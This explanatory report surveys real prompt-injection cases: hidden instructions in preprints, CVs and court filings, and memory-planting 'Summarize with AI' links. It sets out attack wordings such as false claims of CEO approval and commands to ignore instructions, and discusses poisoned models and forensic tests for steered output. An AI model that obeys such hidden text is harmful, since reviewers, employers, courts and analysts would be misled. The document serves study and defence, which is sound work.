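In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported on hidden instructions in preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from 14 universities in eight countries (quoted in Tesio, *Positive review only*, 2025). Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) analysed 18 such papers from arXiv, whose authors had hidden instructions to AI models with tricks such as white text. In ten papers the instruction was to write a positive review, and in three it was to recommend acceptance. More elaborate versions listed the strengths that the review should praise. Seven papers used identical sentences, which their authors probably copied from each other or from a common source.

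One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a test of whether reviewers were obeying the rules on AI, but Lin classes the practice as a new form of research misconduct. The text itself also weakens the defence, because a test needs only a harmless marker that an honest reviewer would be unlikely to write. An instruction to praise the paper is a poor test, since many honest reviews are also positive, and it benefits the person who hid it. Nair, writing for the publishing-services company Enago, quotes an ethics statement from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The statement compares authors who hide such instructions to people who offer a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer would also be wrong to accept it.

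In 2026, conference organisers also used hidden instructions, to catch reviewers who broke rules on AI use. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, led a project that put them into every submitted paper. His team identified hundreds of reviewers who had broken the rules. ICML rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations of its policy on AI-assisted reviewing. The rejected papers were apparently the offending reviewers' own, since many reviewers also submit work.

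NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in papers for models to include telltale phrases in their reviews. Sören Auer, one of the reviewers, found the text and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had written it. He changed his mind after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and reading other reviewers' discussions online. The organisers now tell anyone who reports the text not to penalise the authors. An analyst who finds a hidden instruction could make Auer's mistake, because they can't tell from the text who added it or when.

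These traps are also the best evidence that hidden instructions change what models write outside experiments, since hundreds of reviewers submitted the altered text. But a model that follows an instruction to insert a stock phrase won't necessarily follow one to recommend a bad paper.

### Whether the instructions change a review

It isn't known whether any of Lin's 18 papers got a better review because of its hidden text. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one of the real instructions, in which the model still listed weaknesses despite being instructed not to. The model's review was positive both with and without the hidden text.

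That high starting point makes other results harder to interpret too. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated* (2025), which used about a thousand AI reviews of papers from the 2024 ICLR conference, found that very simple instructions could raise the acceptance rate to 100%. However, many of the models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time, so the attack could add less than five percentage points. The increase can be larger when the reviewer is stricter. The blog Journal Metrics describes an experiment from the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* (2026) in which hidden instructions raised acceptance from 0% to between 99.2% and 100%.

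Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*. It comprised 5,600 tests with manuscripts published before November 2022, when capable chatbots were not yet widely available. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the beginning of a manuscript had more influence than later ones, whereas the ranking and email experiments described earlier found little difference or an advantage for later positions.

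Torrielli and colleagues also found that the instructions could reliably change a review's tone and recommendation. But 78% and 86% are compliance rates. They don't show how many papers would have been wrongly accepted, because a model that would have praised a paper anyway can comply without changing its verdict.

### Job applications

About 1% of CVs contain hidden text meant to influence screening software, but very few contain instructions. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their program looked for text that a person could hardly see, such as tiny letters or letters close in colour to the background. A language model then judged whether each passage was an attempt to manipulate the screening.

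The program flagged 2,030 CVs. In more than 90% of them, the hidden text was a list of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Such text is a crafted input, but it contains no commands. Hidden instructions appeared in 9.5% of the flagged CVs in one dataset and 4.3% in the other, a total of about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400 of all those checked.

Many of the applicants who hid text in their CVs probably weren't thinking of language models. In the dataset with the longer history, 0.6% to 0.8% of CVs already contained hidden text between 2019 and 2023, when much screening software simply matched keywords. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation. They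 also had no data on hiring decisions, so they couldn't tell whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, come closer to measuring an effect. They work for the job site Indeed, where they found instructions in real CVs, always in very small white type. They wrote ten similar texts and tried each on five OpenAI models in 24 setups, for 1,200 tests. In each test, a model compared 50 CVs with the requirements of 50 jobs and gave 485 ratings, from 0 (no evidence that the applicant meets the requirement) to 4. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a statistically significant fall in the share of zeros.

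| Model | Tests in which the attack succeeded | Weakest setup | Strongest setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |

The most effective text claimed that the chief executive had already approved the applicant. It succeeded in 47% of tests, compared with 17% for a plain command to ignore the instructions. False claims of authority also worked better than direct commands in the experiments on security logs and email summaries. Success rates for appeals to pity ranged from 8% for an applicant who ran a children's charity to 31% for a single parent.

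The best defence put tags around the CV and added warnings immediately before and after it that the applicant was trying to manipulate the rating. It reduced the attack's success rate across all models to 4%, compared with 34% to 54% in setups without warnings or tags. Akdemir and Levy gave the same warning about every altered CV, without first checking whether the model could detect the attack. The only downside they report is that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. They leave the effect on the overall quality of the ratings to future work, but using the warning for every applicant could plausibly hurt honest ones.

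A text could also change some ratings and still have a success rate of 0%. With 485 ratings, about a third of them zeros, the share of zeros would have to fall by at least five percentage points for the change to be statistically significant. Smaller changes count as failures, although a single changed rating could decide whether one applicant gets an interview. On the other hand, the researchers inserted each text three times under its own heading, which made the attacks stronger than a single hidden sentence.

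### Court filings

In May 2026, a labour judge in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers R$84,200 (about US$16,000). They represented a tractor operator who was claiming overtime. O Dia's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* (2026) reports that their petition contained instructions in white text for AI models to contest it only superficially and not to challenge the documents. These instructions suit the employer's software better than the court's, because the defendant contests a petition, but the judge thought they could have affected either. Galileu, the labour courts' AI assistant, flagged and blocked the text.

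The instruction probably wouldn't have mattered even without Galileu. According to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the employer never responded to the claims, so the worker won by default. O Dia reports that he received only part of what he asked for. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that the judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings, imposed the fine mainly as a deterrent and didn't punish the worker.

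The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the court and said they had wanted to protect their client from improper use of AI. Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI* reports that the bar association suspended both, then lifted one suspension at the end of May after a technical check failed to confirm that the lawyer had touched the electronic file. One innocent explanation for a hidden instruction is that it came from a borrowed template. Akdemir and Levy similarly note that a job applicant may have used a tool that added the instruction to their CV without asking.

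Other Brazilian cases followed. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026), which also promotes a company's detection tool, lists five. In one, the Supreme Court's security software found a line in a page header instructing the model to refuse commands. In another, two lawyers in São Paulo hid an instruction to draft a ruling dismissing the claim against their client. The Superior Court of Justice, which found two of the five, now records such attempts in the case files.

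In the cruder Connecticut case, a man representing himself against the New York Bariatric Group filed a motion on 24 July 2026 with tiny white text at the top and bottom telling any AI model to agree with him. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* says the judge spotted the text on a printout, while Tom's Hardware says a court clerk noticed unusual spacing.

The state's courts don't use AI to review or decide filings, and the judge read the motion on paper before denying it. On 6 August, he still ordered the man to submit all future filings in person on paper. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* explains that the decision treats the attempt as an abuse whether or not it succeeded, and cites the ruling from Parauapebas. It also compares the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side cannot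 answer. National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It* adds that the man had continued after a warning, with a hidden greeting and a link to a vampire video.

He called the text an audit of whether the court used AI, but output that agreed with his motion could have had other causes. The authors' claim to have been testing reviewers has the same weakness. The later greeting would have been a better test of whether the court used AI.

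The news site 404 Media gave ChatGPT a motion in which a Connecticut man had hidden instructions for AI, and asked for a ruling, according to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*. ChatGPT ruled against the man. When the journalists asked about hidden instructions, it answered that it had noticed and ignored them, and that they cast doubt on his good faith. The ruling is useful evidence that the attack failed on that occasion, but ChatGPT's explanation is weaker evidence because a model's account of its own reasoning after a leading question may be wrong.

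### Links that plant preferences in an assistant's memory

Some companies have placed instructions behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations unrelated to the page.

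Microsoft (2026) searched 60 days of email traffic for such links and found 50 distinct requests from 31 companies in fields including health, finance, law and marketing. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Many probably used ready-made tools that vendors advertise as a way to get cited by AI assistants.

Many defences against hidden instructions would miss this method, because the assistant receives the instruction as the user's own request rather than in a document that software could mark as untrusted. Its effect would also be hard to trace. An analyst who clicked a button in March might get a summary in June that relies heavily on one company's reports, and none of the June documents would contain anything suspicious. The analyst can, however, review the saved memories in the assistant's settings and delete any that seem out of place.

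Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many assistants stored the preference or how many users later got a biased answer. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its assistant, Copilot. Instructions on ordinary web pages seem to fail most of the time, as they did in Khodayari and colleagues' tests.

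### Why the counts can be too low or too high

The number of detected cases depends heavily on the detector. To compare detectors, Zhang and colleagues assembled 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. They report how many of the 100 each detector found and its *precision*, the share of its alarms that were correct. Dividing the number found by the precision gives the total number of alarms, which a careless researcher might mistake for the number of cases.

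| Program | Confirmed cases found | Precision | Total alarms | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 5 of 100 | 45.5% | about 11 | 0.1% |
| PromptArmor | 7 of 100 | 58.3% | about 12 | 0.1% |
| DataSentinel | 87 of 100 | 0.9% | about 9,700 | 97% |

The true figure in this test was 1%. PromptGuard and PromptArmor look mainly for commands, so they missed nearly all the hidden lists of skills. DataSentinel flagged almost everything.

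Zhang and colleagues' own program is much better, but their claim that its 1% figure is a lower bound needs qualification. They ran it and a second program on 62,029 CVs and checked samples by hand. Their own program raised 793 alarms, of which an estimated 110 were false, for instance because of decorative text or fragments of watermarks. The second program found 41 real cases that the first had missed. The false alarms outnumber the known misses, so the known errors make the count slightly too high.

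There could be many more errors that the researchers did not find. They also checked 100 of the 61,151 CVs that neither program had flagged and found no hidden text, but a sample of 100 could contain no cases even if 3% of the CVs had hidden text. That would be about 1,800 missed cases, more than twice the number of alarms.

Counts can also grow when they are repeated. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, gives "over 50 companies" instead of Microsoft's 31, apparently because the 50 requests were mistaken for companies. Saying that 1% of CVs contained hidden instructions overstates how common they were by a factor of about fourteen. A survey of the papers under review at NeurIPS could have wrongly attributed the organisers' own text to thousands of authors.

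Other counts are too low because of where people looked. Microsoft's count covers links in emails, so it would miss a button that nobody emailed. Courts without scanning software rely on someone noticing odd spacing. In all of these cases, people were searching for hidden or recognisable commands, so they would miss a planted document that makes a false claim in ordinary visible text.

Successful attempts may also be harder to find than failed ones. The Brazilian text became public because software blocked it, and the Connecticut text because someone noticed it on the page. If a hidden instruction had improved a review or removed a fact from a summary, the output might have looked normal, and nobody would have had reason to search the file.

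## How analysts reason about error and deception

An analyst who notices something odd in a summary has to decide whether anyone intended it. Technical checks can supply evidence, but a person still has to weigh it, and people make predictable mistakes in doing so. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) uses psychology experiments to explain why military deception so often works. Heuer, who had specialised in analytical methods at the CIA, wrote about double agents and leaked war plans. But most of his argument is about how the target thinks, so it applies fairly well to someone reading an AI model's summary.

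### Deception that confirms a belief

Heuer mainly argues that it is far easier to reinforce a belief than to change one. People form an impression quickly, fit new information into it and explain away the rest. His most extreme example is a German agent whom British intelligence had secretly turned during the Second World War. The British later tried to discredit him, hoping that the Germans would trust other British-controlled agents more. The Germans went on believing that he was loyal, however blatantly he misbehaved.

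Evidence also arrives a little at a time, and a single report is rarely enough to change anyone's mind. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, US analysts compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never examined the accumulated evidence as a whole.

In the warehouse case, the arsonist's friends would therefore benefit from blaming the wiring if the analyst already thinks old warehouses have bad wiring. An analyst who later reads about petrol can easily suppose that somebody stored it there.

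Heuer cites experiments showing that people are more confident in a small, consistent body of evidence than in a larger one with contradictions. A one-page summary that omits disagreements between its sources may therefore make an analyst more confident than the sources themselves would. People are also bad at noticing gaps. In one experiment Heuer cites, experts received diagrams of the ways a system could fail, and those whose diagrams lacked whole branches didn't recognise what was missing. An analyst may similarly fail to notice what a summary leaves out.

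False impressions can also outlast the evidence for them. In another experiment, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received made-up scores. Even after the experimenters admitted this, the scores still influenced how good the participants thought they were at the task. So an analyst who deletes thirty planted posts about wiring may still feel that wiring is the likely cause.

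Heuer cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968 as historical evidence. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. These figures fit Heuer's claim but don't test it, because he gives no separate success rate for deceptions that went against the target's beliefs. Whaley's list may also leave out many failed deceptions, since historians can easily overlook a deception that surprised nobody.

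### Seeing deception that is not there

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can remember examples. Historians write about famous deceptions and not about the many operations that involved none, so Heuer expected analysts to overestimate how common deception is. An analyst who has just read about white text in court filings could easily overestimate the chance that the next odd summary is the result of deception.

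Deception is also a satisfying explanation because it makes accidents look like somebody's plan. Heuer warns that almost any evidence can be made to fit it, and that once an analyst assumes deception, the idea is "almost immune to disconfirmation". He blames this for the CIA's long struggle to decide whether Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector, was genuine. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack, but the visit was genuine.

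In ten of Whaley's cases, one side got hold of the other's detailed plans before an attack. The recipients believed all five fake sets of plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least nine of the ten wrong only about 1% of the time. But these cases also come from a list of surprises, which may leave out defenders who believed a genuine plan and prepared for the attack.

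Heuer therefore doubted that analysts could protect themselves just by being more alert. Alertness helps someone who has never considered deception, but beyond that it may only make analysts more sceptical of all the evidence, and analysts who trust the evidence less rely more on what they already believed. If the deceiver is reinforcing that belief, the evidence analysts dismiss as fake will almost certainly be the evidence that contradicts it. A warning about planted documents could then lead the analyst to discard the reports of petrol and keep the posts about wiring.

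The ten leaked plans fit this paradox but are a poor test of it, because Heuer doesn't say how suspicious the recipients were. He also cites no experiment comparing warned analysts with unwarned ones.

### Four ways to miss deception

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, were more concerned about analysts who never seriously consider deception. They worked at MITRE, a US research organisation, and list four failures:

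- *Missing the anomaly.* The analyst doesn't notice that the summary never mentions petrol, or dismisses the gap as unimportant.
- *Blaming collection or processing.* The analyst notices the gap and puts it down to a bad scan or a software fault.
- *Not linking the anomaly to deception.* The analyst finds the thirty posts oddly alike but doesn't consider that planted posts would look like this.
- *Not supporting the deception hypothesis.* The analyst suspects planting but never works out who would gain from it or checks the suspicion against all the evidence.

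Analysts who blame a processing fault are often right. Stech and Elsässer describe deception as relatively rare, whereas bad scans and software faults turn up in nearly every large collection.

They suggest distinguishing a fault in one channel from a coordinated deception by looking for a consistent pattern across many events and sources. A single report isn't enough, because a broken sensor or a lying informant can produce the same false report as an organised campaign. Unrelated faults are unlikely to form a consistent pattern, while a deceiver has to keep the false reports consistent with each other.

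A fault in the program that extracts text from PDFs can damage every PDF in the same way, so consistent errors aren't suspicious in themselves. Errors are more suspicious if they come from unrelated sources and programs and all favour the same conclusion.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer developed *analysis of competing hypotheses* in the 1970s to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) lists its eight steps. An analyst who has learned that the sentence about an electrical fault is false could apply them as follows.

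1. Identify the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently. Here they are "I erred", "the model erred", "the source is honestly wrong" and "someone steered this".
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis, including evidence that ought to exist but doesn't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge which items best separate the hypotheses.
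4. Reconsider the hypotheses and delete evidence that doesn't help to separate them.
5. Draw a tentative conclusion by trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Name future observations that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

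The method treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, but these four can overlap. Analysts can work around this by asking which hypothesis explains how the error started. Stech and Elsässer also add "other" to every list of hypotheses.

With some invented evidence, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | I erred | The model erred | The source is honestly wrong | Someone steered this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
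| The summary gives only the electrical theory | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Eleven of the documents rule out an electrical fault | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Most of the thirty posts are older than the newspaper report they seem to repeat | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The sentence cites a real document | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

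The citation fits every hypothesis, so the analyst deletes it. Of the remaining evidence, one item counts against "I erred" and two count against "the source is honestly wrong". None of it contradicts the other two hypotheses.

That tie is a problem because a method that prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it will rarely rule out deception if almost any evidence can be made to fit deception. The early posts are what a planting campaign would produce, and a model error doesn't explain them, but the table treats them as equally consistent with steering and with a model error. The table also leaves out how often models make mistakes.

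### An experiment with fifty analysts

In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls the method of that name "a surprisingly effective, proven process". The experimental evidence is much less favourable. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation either to use the method after half a day of training or to work without it.

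The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of twelve characteristics was in each tribe. Combining this information gives a 46% chance that he came from the Conda tribe and a 31% chance for the next most likely tribe.

| | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
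| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The trained analysts were more careful in some respects but no more accurate. Most didn't follow the method. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as their training required, while nineteen combined the evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues think combining both is the better strategy because it uses more information. The experiment therefore shows how the method works in practice, which may differ from how it would work if analysts followed it exactly.

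The groups were small, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of roughly 25 percentage points in accuracy to a similar gain. Earlier studies were no larger. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 participants in which the method reduced bias towards an early favourite, but only among people without experience as analysts.

The task also involved no deception, since the captured man had taken a truth serum. The analysts were given all four hypotheses, but in real work they would have to think of them themselves, and Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at producing a full set. The method may be most useful in an analysis pipeline for getting analysts to list deliberate manipulation as a hypothesis, which this experiment couldn't measure. Dhami and colleagues, though, expect the method to do worse on messy real problems than on their tidy one.

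### How much an anomaly should count

Stech and Elsässer changed Heuer's method to deal with evidence that merely fits a hypothesis. For each item, the analyst estimates how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false. In their example, analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and take it as a sign of uranium enrichment. But engineers also use krypton to find leaks in oil pipes, so the gas could well be there without any enrichment. Pope and Jøsang reply that Heuer's instructions were already general enough to allow this reading, though they agree that analysts need to consider both cases.

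Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of such evidence. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)}$$

where *D* is deception and *E* is the anomaly. The odds before the anomaly, multiplied by how many times likelier the anomaly is under deception, give the odds after it.

Suppose one wrong sentence in a hundred results from deliberate steering, so the odds of deception start at 1 to 99. The analyst then finds an anomaly that is ten times as likely under deception as under all the innocent explanations together. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A second, independent anomaly of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 99, or about 50%.

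| Probability at the start | After one anomaly | After two independent anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

The starting probability matters a great deal, but nobody has good figures for it. Even a rough range can keep an analyst from treating one strong anomaly as proof.

The second anomaly counts in full only if the first doesn't already make the second likely. Suppose two documents have each lost a paragraph, and a single fault in the parser, the program that splits files into text and fields, would have removed both. The second missing paragraph adds nothing, and the probability of deception stays at 9%. If the analyst confirms that the parser is at fault, even the first missing paragraph is no longer much evidence of deception.

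The factor of ten also depends on knowing how often the anomaly occurs without tampering. Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert about Alice. The clean Qwen model also dismissed 71% of them, so one dismissed alert raises a 1% suspicion that Qwen is poisoned only to 1.4%. With Llama, whose clean version dismissed 20%, it raises the suspicion to nearly 5%.

Weak evidence can add up, so an analyst who deletes it may lose a lot. When the odds are multiplied, six independent items that are each 1.5 times as likely under deception as without it count for slightly more than one item that is eleven times as likely. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, point out that a deceiver may fake or hide the strongest indicators, and that small details, which can be harder to control, may then contradict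 them. An analyst who has deleted those details will miss the contradiction.

The same arithmetic can test Heuer's paradox. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the fire was arson, then reads a report of petrol that is ten times as likely if the fire was arson as if it was an accident. The odds of arson rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%. If a warning about planted documents makes the analyst trust the report less and treat it as only twice as likely under arson, the odds are 2:4, or 33%, and the analyst again thinks the fire was probably an accident.

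So even an analyst who calculates correctly can end up closer to their original belief after a warning. This is reasonable if many such reports are fake, but a mistake if this one is genuine and the analyst had no particular reason to doubt it. The calculation doesn't show how often warnings do harm in practice, but it suggests that evidence about the particular document, such as its provenance, is more useful than general suspicion.

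### The Midway test

Stech and Elsässer tried their method on the Battle of Midway in June 1942. The Japanese navy planned to invade Midway Island and destroy the US aircraft carriers when they came to retake it. US codebreakers had worked out most of the plan, and the carriers were already waiting nearby. To hide this, the US fleet sent false radio traffic to suggest that the carriers were still in the Southwest Pacific.

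The researchers gave a 70% starting probability to the Japanese expectation that the US fleet would be surprised and then come to retake the island, and 9% to an ambush. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and observations with a probability for each link, to connect the hypotheses to the evidence the Japanese had. This included the facts that nobody had sighted the US carriers in the South Pacific since 17 May and that patrols from Midway had begun to fly 700 miles out instead of 500. The probability of an ambush was 10% on the evidence available in April, 70% in May and 98% on 3 June.

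For the probability of an ambush to rise from 9% to 98%, the evidence as a whole has to be about 500 times more likely under an ambush than otherwise. Stech and Elsässer chose the underlying probabilities themselves, more than sixty years after the battle. When they simply counted the items of evidence, they found nine for an ambush and seven against, compared with eight for and nine against the response the Japanese expected. The rise to 98% therefore comes mainly from the probabilities, which would have been much harder to choose without knowing who won.

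Because deception did take place at Midway, the method would also have to be tested on cases without deception to learn how often it raises false alarms. Before the battle, the Japanese had considered all three main possibilities, including the ambush, but the method could at least have made them weigh these against all the evidence at once, which they never did.

### Withholding a conclusion

An analyst who has found two good anomalies may still put the chance of deception at 50% when a report is due that afternoon. Pareschi (2026) proposes a rule for such cases in *Analytic Abduction*. He describes analysis of competing hypotheses as the established way to keep rival explanations open, but says it leaves analysts to judge for themselves when to commit to one.

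In his framework, a language model suggests explanations and software scores how well each fits the evidence. The scores aren't probabilities, so several explanations can score highly at once. The organisation sets a minimum score and a minimum lead, both higher when a mistake would be more harmful. It adopts an explanation only if that explanation reaches the minimum score and has at least the minimum lead over any rival that would require a different action.

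In one example, a computer intrusion began with a compromised software update, and the intruders then did nothing for about ninety days. The possible culprits are a criminal group (score 0.832), a patient state intelligence service (0.812) and a state service imitating criminals (0.799). All three pass the minimum of 0.75, but the criminal group leads by only 0.02, less than the required 0.10.

Pareschi would therefore give the decision-maker all three explanations and list the evidence that could distinguish them, such as signs that the intruders tried to make money from their access. He argues that this would also stop a team from adopting the first confident answer it gets, which will often be the model's.

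The organisation can still take steps that make sense under every explanation. In the warehouse case, the analyst could report that the cause is unresolved, preserve the original files and look for witnesses.

Pareschi illustrates his framework with examples but has not tested it as a remedy. He calls the examples stylised and says they don't validate the settings for any particular field. His other worked example, a disease outbreak, also ends without a conclusion, so a rule that never reached a conclusion would have done equally well on both.

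He acknowledges that the scoring software can handle negation poorly. That would be a serious weakness in a dispute over whether investigators found an electrical fault or ruled one out. An explanation also can't be chosen unless someone puts it on the list.

An attacker could also exploit the rule. Pareschi describes one who deliberately makes the evidence ambiguous so that the defender never reaches a decision. This would be enough for the arsonist's friends, who don't need the analyst to blame faulty wiring as long as nobody concludes that it was arson.

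## Tests that separate one's own error from a steered conclusion

Suppose the report blamed the warehouse fire on an electrical fault, and the analyst has since learned that this was wrong. Seven tests can help the analyst find out how the claim got into the report. The table shows the result each explanation predicts and which innocent causes can look like steering.

| Test | Analyst error | Model error | Honest but bad data | Deliberate steering | Innocent cause that looks like steering |
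|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the originals, then collect them again | The model's unedited output is right | The output is wrong, the sources are right | The source adds a dated correction | Posts change or vanish without explanation | Websites delete old pages |
| Compare the visible page with the model's text | They match | They match | They match | Extra text if someone hid an instruction, otherwise a match | Picture descriptions, extraction faults |
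| Rerun with other prompts and models | The error never appears in the output | The error comes and goes | The error persists | Planted documents: it persists. Hidden instruction or poisoned model: it may come and go | The developer updated the model |
| Remove sources | No relevant effect | No source consistently matters | The error disappears with the mistaken source and its copies | The error disappears with the planted or crafted documents | A joke, or a source that deserves its influence |
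| Add known-answer items | The model passes | The model fails on similar items | The model passes | Poisoned model: it fails on items with the trigger. Otherwise it passes | An unusual name or dialect |
| Compare error rates between groups | Equal | Equal or different | Equal | Different if one group contains crafted text, equal if someone invented the documents | Slang, translation |
| Check provenance and timing | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | Copies lead back to an honest source | Copies appear before their supposed source, or one person runs many accounts | Time zones, shared networks |

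No single row separates all four explanations, so the analyst needs several tests. But if seven independent tests each have a 5% false alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm in about 30% of cases without an attack. It helps to write down in advance which results would count as suspicious.

### Saving the files and checking one's own work

Web pages change and disappear, and opening and re-saving a suspicious PDF may destroy traces in it. The analyst therefore starts by saving the original files, the extracted text, the ranking, the complete input to the model, the model's version and settings, and its unedited output. Software can also calculate a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file later. A hash can't show that the file was genuine when the analyst saved it.

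Comparing the report with the unedited output takes a few minutes and should catch most of the analyst's own mistakes. If the output gave both theories or rejected the electrical one, the analyst introduced the error while writing. If the false sentence is in the output, the analyst should check the documents it cites. If those documents rule out an electrical fault, the model misread them or something else in its input influenced it. If they give the wiring as the cause, the analyst has to find out why their authors wrote that.

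An analyst who finds a mistake of their own still has to check whether someone steered them into it. Planted posts may have put the electrical theory at the top of the summary, where a hurried reader was likely to copy it.

Collecting the same pages again a week later can show what has changed. A dated correction in the newspaper suggests an honest error. Posts that have disappeared are more suspicious, but people also delete posts when they learn that they were wrong.

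### Comparing the visible page with the model's text

To find hidden text, the analyst can take a screenshot of the page, extract the text with character-recognition software, and compare it with the text the model received. Words that only the model received may be a hidden instruction. If some words appear only on screen, the parser may have lost a paragraph, which can make a careful article misleading by accident.

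Much of the extra text will be harmless, such as menus, cookie notices and image descriptions for blind readers. A match rules out a hidden instruction in that file, but not a planted document or a poisoned model, since neither needs hidden text.

Dekens offers a training exercise with a web page, a PDF and a spreadsheet, each containing instruction-like text that isn't obvious to a reader. Trainees save copies, search for the text and then demonstrate its effect on an AI tool's output. The last step matters because models ignore many hidden instructions, so finding one doesn't show that it caused the error. An analyst can test this by deleting only the hidden passage and running each version ten times. If the electrical fault appears in nine summaries with the passage and one without it, the passage almost certainly had an effect. If it appears in nine of each, the cause is probably elsewhere.

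### Rerunning with other prompts and models

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the analyst needs to know how much the summary varies between runs on the same input. If the electrical fault appears in three of ten runs, the model may simply be unreliable on these documents. If it appears in all ten, the analyst can reword the question, switch to another model and count again.

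An error that survives all these changes probably comes from the documents, whether or not their authors were honest. If the error disappears with a new model, the cause is harder to identify. The old model may have misread the text, followed a hidden instruction that the new one ignored, or learned the error from poisoned data. The developer may also have updated the model between runs.

Agreement between models doesn't rule out crafted text. In Yao and colleagues' tests, forged notes that claimed certainty nearly always misled a second model too.

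### Removing sources one at a time, then together

The analyst can also remove one document, run the model again and see whether the false claim becomes less likely. Researchers call this leave-one-out and score each document *i* as

$$s_i = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{all documents}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{all documents except } i)$$

Removing one document at a time works if a single document caused the error, but not if several documents support the same claim. Suppose two posts blame the wiring. The model repeats the claim 95% of the time with both posts, 94% with either one and 5% with neither. Each post looks unimportant because removing it alone lowers the rate by only one percentage point, even though removing both lowers it by 90.

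The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, deals with this problem by averaging how much each document raises the probability when the documents are added in random order. Here, the post added first raises it by 89 points and the other by 1. Each post is added first half the time, so both score 45 points.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding planted passages. In some tests they inserted the same command five times into a long story, meeting transcript or set of encyclopedia paragraphs. In others they added five false texts to a retrieval collection. The table shows the share of planted passages each method found with Llama 3.1 8B, across three datasets for each kind of test.

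| Method | Inserted commands | False texts |
|---|---|---|
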